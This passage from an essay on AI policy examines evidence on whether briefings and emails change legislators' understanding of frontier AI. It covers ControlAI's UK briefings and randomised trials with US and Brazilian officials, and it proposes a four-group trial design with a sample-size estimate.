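It is also hard to tell what the briefings changed in government. ControlAI had briefed the Prime Minister's office by May 2026. At the end of November Burnham called for an international agreement that people must always keep control of AI, which is close to what the campaign wanted. But 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* credits his talks with the AI Security Institute and the heads of AI companies, and mentions a recent attack on a government department. Ben Lake, one of the amendment's sponsors, was due to lead the Commons chamber's first debate on regulating advanced AI on 19 November. Speaking beforehand, he cited AI systems that had hacked companies and a warning from an engineer who had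 left Anthropic (Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*), both of which he could have learned about from the news.

### An experiment with 7,300 state legislators

In late 2021 Schiff and Schiff, two of the researchers behind the state survey described earlier, ran an experiment on all roughly 7,300 state legislators in the US. They worked with a non-partisan think tank to write six versions of an email about AI, and randomly assigned one to each legislator. Every version included an invitation to a webinar that December.

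Some emails told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error, or the growing competition between the US and China. Others gave neutral information with a fact sheet. Emails of both types emphasised either economic and geopolitical effects or social and ethical ones. A control group received only basic information about the think tank and a link to its website.

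The researchers recorded whether legislators clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it. Stories raised engagement by about 30% compared with the control email and worked as well as expert information. Ethical and economic subjects did equally well, regardless of party. Engagement was much higher in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions, and in states that had not yet passed a law on AI.

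The 30% is a relative increase. If 10 in every 100 legislators had responded to the control email, 13 would have responded to the email with a story. Part of the difference may be due to the links, since a think tank's home page is less tempting to click on than a story about a wrongful arrest.

The experiment is strong evidence about how to get legislators' attention. Schiff and Schiff's claim that stories appear to help legislators "get up to speed quickly" goes beyond that evidence, because a click does not show that anyone learned anything. A legislator might open the fact sheet and read only the heading, or ignore the email because she already knew what was in it. The higher engagement in states without an AI law even suggests that clicks may sometimes indicate a lack of knowledge. Some clicks may also have come from aides rather than legislators.

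Stories and fact sheets could attract equally many clicks but affect understanding very differently. The story of Robert Williams is memorable, but a reader could conclude from it that AI's main problem is bad facial recognition. The emails also predate ChatGPT and were not about frontier developers. An equivalent story today might be the break-in at Hugging Face. Readers would learn from it that models can cause harm before release, provided the email explained that the models involved were still in testing.

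### Trials on other subjects

Researchers studying other policies have tracked what officials did after the first click. In the best-known example, *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Jonas Hjort, Diana Moreira, Gautam Rao and Juan Francisco Santini ran two experiments that together involved 2,150 Brazilian municipalities.

In one experiment, researchers asked local leaders what effect they expected a policy to have, and offered them the results of studies that had measured it. Leaders were willing to pay for the results, valued studies with large samples more, and changed their estimates after seeing the results. In a second experiment, the researchers invited a random group of mayors to a session on reminder letters to taxpayers, a cheap measure that research had shown to work. Informing mayors about this research raised by 10 percentage points the probability that their municipality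 adopted the letters.

In the 2021 paper *Lawmakers' Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved*, Max Crowley and colleagues randomly assigned some US congressional offices to a service that connected them with researchers on child and family policy. Those offices later rated research as more valuable for understanding issues than the control offices did, and the bills they introduced made more use of research evidence.

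In an earlier trial, Daniel Butler and David Nickerson polled New Mexico's voters about a spending proposal in 2008 and sent a random selection of state legislators the results for their own districts. Legislators who got the results were much more likely to vote the way their constituents wanted than those who didn't.

These trials show that researchers can randomly assign information to politicians and track what they believe, write and vote for. They also strongly suggest that politicians sometimes respond to evidence. A short, factual session on AI development practices could plausibly correct a false belief, as the information provided in the studies did for leaders in Brazil.

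The effect on policy is less likely to carry over to frontier AI. A mayor can start sending reminder letters almost alone, and good studies had shown that the letters bring in money. A member of Congress is one of 535, and there is no comparable evidence on whether, for example, requiring approval before release makes frontier models safer. The New Mexico legislators also learned something that mattered directly to their re-election. Facts about how developers work, such as that staff use a model for months before customers do, seldom matter in that way.

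Crowley and colleagues' measure of evidence in bills is useful, but a trial on AI would need to add to it. A bill could cite a dozen papers on model evaluations and still be written as if risk begins at release. Someone would also have to check whether the clauses fit the way developers work, preferably without knowing which offices had received the help.

### The missing trial

Nobody seems to have combined these methods in a trial about frontier AI by randomly assigning legislators to different briefings and testing their knowledge before the briefing, immediately after it and about six months later.

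Four groups would be enough to start with. The first would hear a neutral account of how developers train, test, use and release models, from someone such as a parliamentary researcher. The second would get ControlAI's briefing, and the third a briefing and demonstration by a frontier developer. The fourth would spend the same 45 minutes on an unrelated subject, such as flood defences, and be briefed on AI only after the final test. The researchers would need this fourth group to distinguish what legislators learned in the briefings from what they learned from newspapers, which would be a considerable amount in a year like 2026.

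Most of the questions could test the seven facts, worded differently each time so that participants could not rely on remembering earlier answers. For a harder question, participants would read a draft clause, perhaps the definition of "used or deployed" in Sobel's amendment, and say whether it covers a model that only staff can use. They could also explain in a few sentences how a model might come to deceive people even though nobody programmed it to. Two specialists would mark these answers without knowing who had attended which briefing.

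Questions about how dangerous superintelligence is, or whether to ban it, would go in a separate, unscored part because they have no agreed answers. Separating them would directly address the doubt about ControlAI's signatures. If ControlAI's briefing raised both knowledge and support for a ban, García Martínez's inference would be much more plausible. If it raised only support, it would have persuaded people without teaching them how models are made. The same comparison would show whether a developer's demonstration impressed legislators without informing them.

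The trial would not have to be enormous. A common approximation for the number of people needed in each group is

*n* ≈ 16 × (1 − *r*<sup>2</sup>) / *d*<sup>2</sup>,

where *d* is the difference to detect, in standard deviations, and *r* is the correlation between a person's first and last scores. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level. For half a standard deviation and a correlation of 0.6, *n* is 16 × 0.64 / 0.25 ≈ 41, or 164 people in four groups. If a quarter of them missed the last test, the researchers would need about 219 at the start. ControlAI briefed 126 parliamentarians in about a year and a half with a small team, so this is ambitious but possible, especially across several legislatures.

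Getting legislators to take the test would still be the main difficulty. Researchers could help by promising never to publish individual scores and by giving the first two tests in the room. The first test might teach legislators something or make them listen for the answers, so a randomly chosen part of each group should skip it. Legislators also talk to one another, as the growth of ControlAI's campaign shows. If those in the neutral group passed on what they had heard, the differences between groups would shrink. Assigning whole committees or state legislatures to a single briefing would reduce this problem, but the trial would then need more people.

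The researchers should publish their questions and planned comparisons in advance, and the people who give the briefings should not mark the tests. The researchers could also track participants' bills and amendments for a year or two, though with so few people they would probably detect only large effects on legislation.

ControlAI could run a simpler version at little cost. Because it averages about two introductory briefings a week, many people who agree to meet have to wait anyway. It could decide by lot who goes first, and have an independent researcher give the same quiz to those already briefed and those still waiting.
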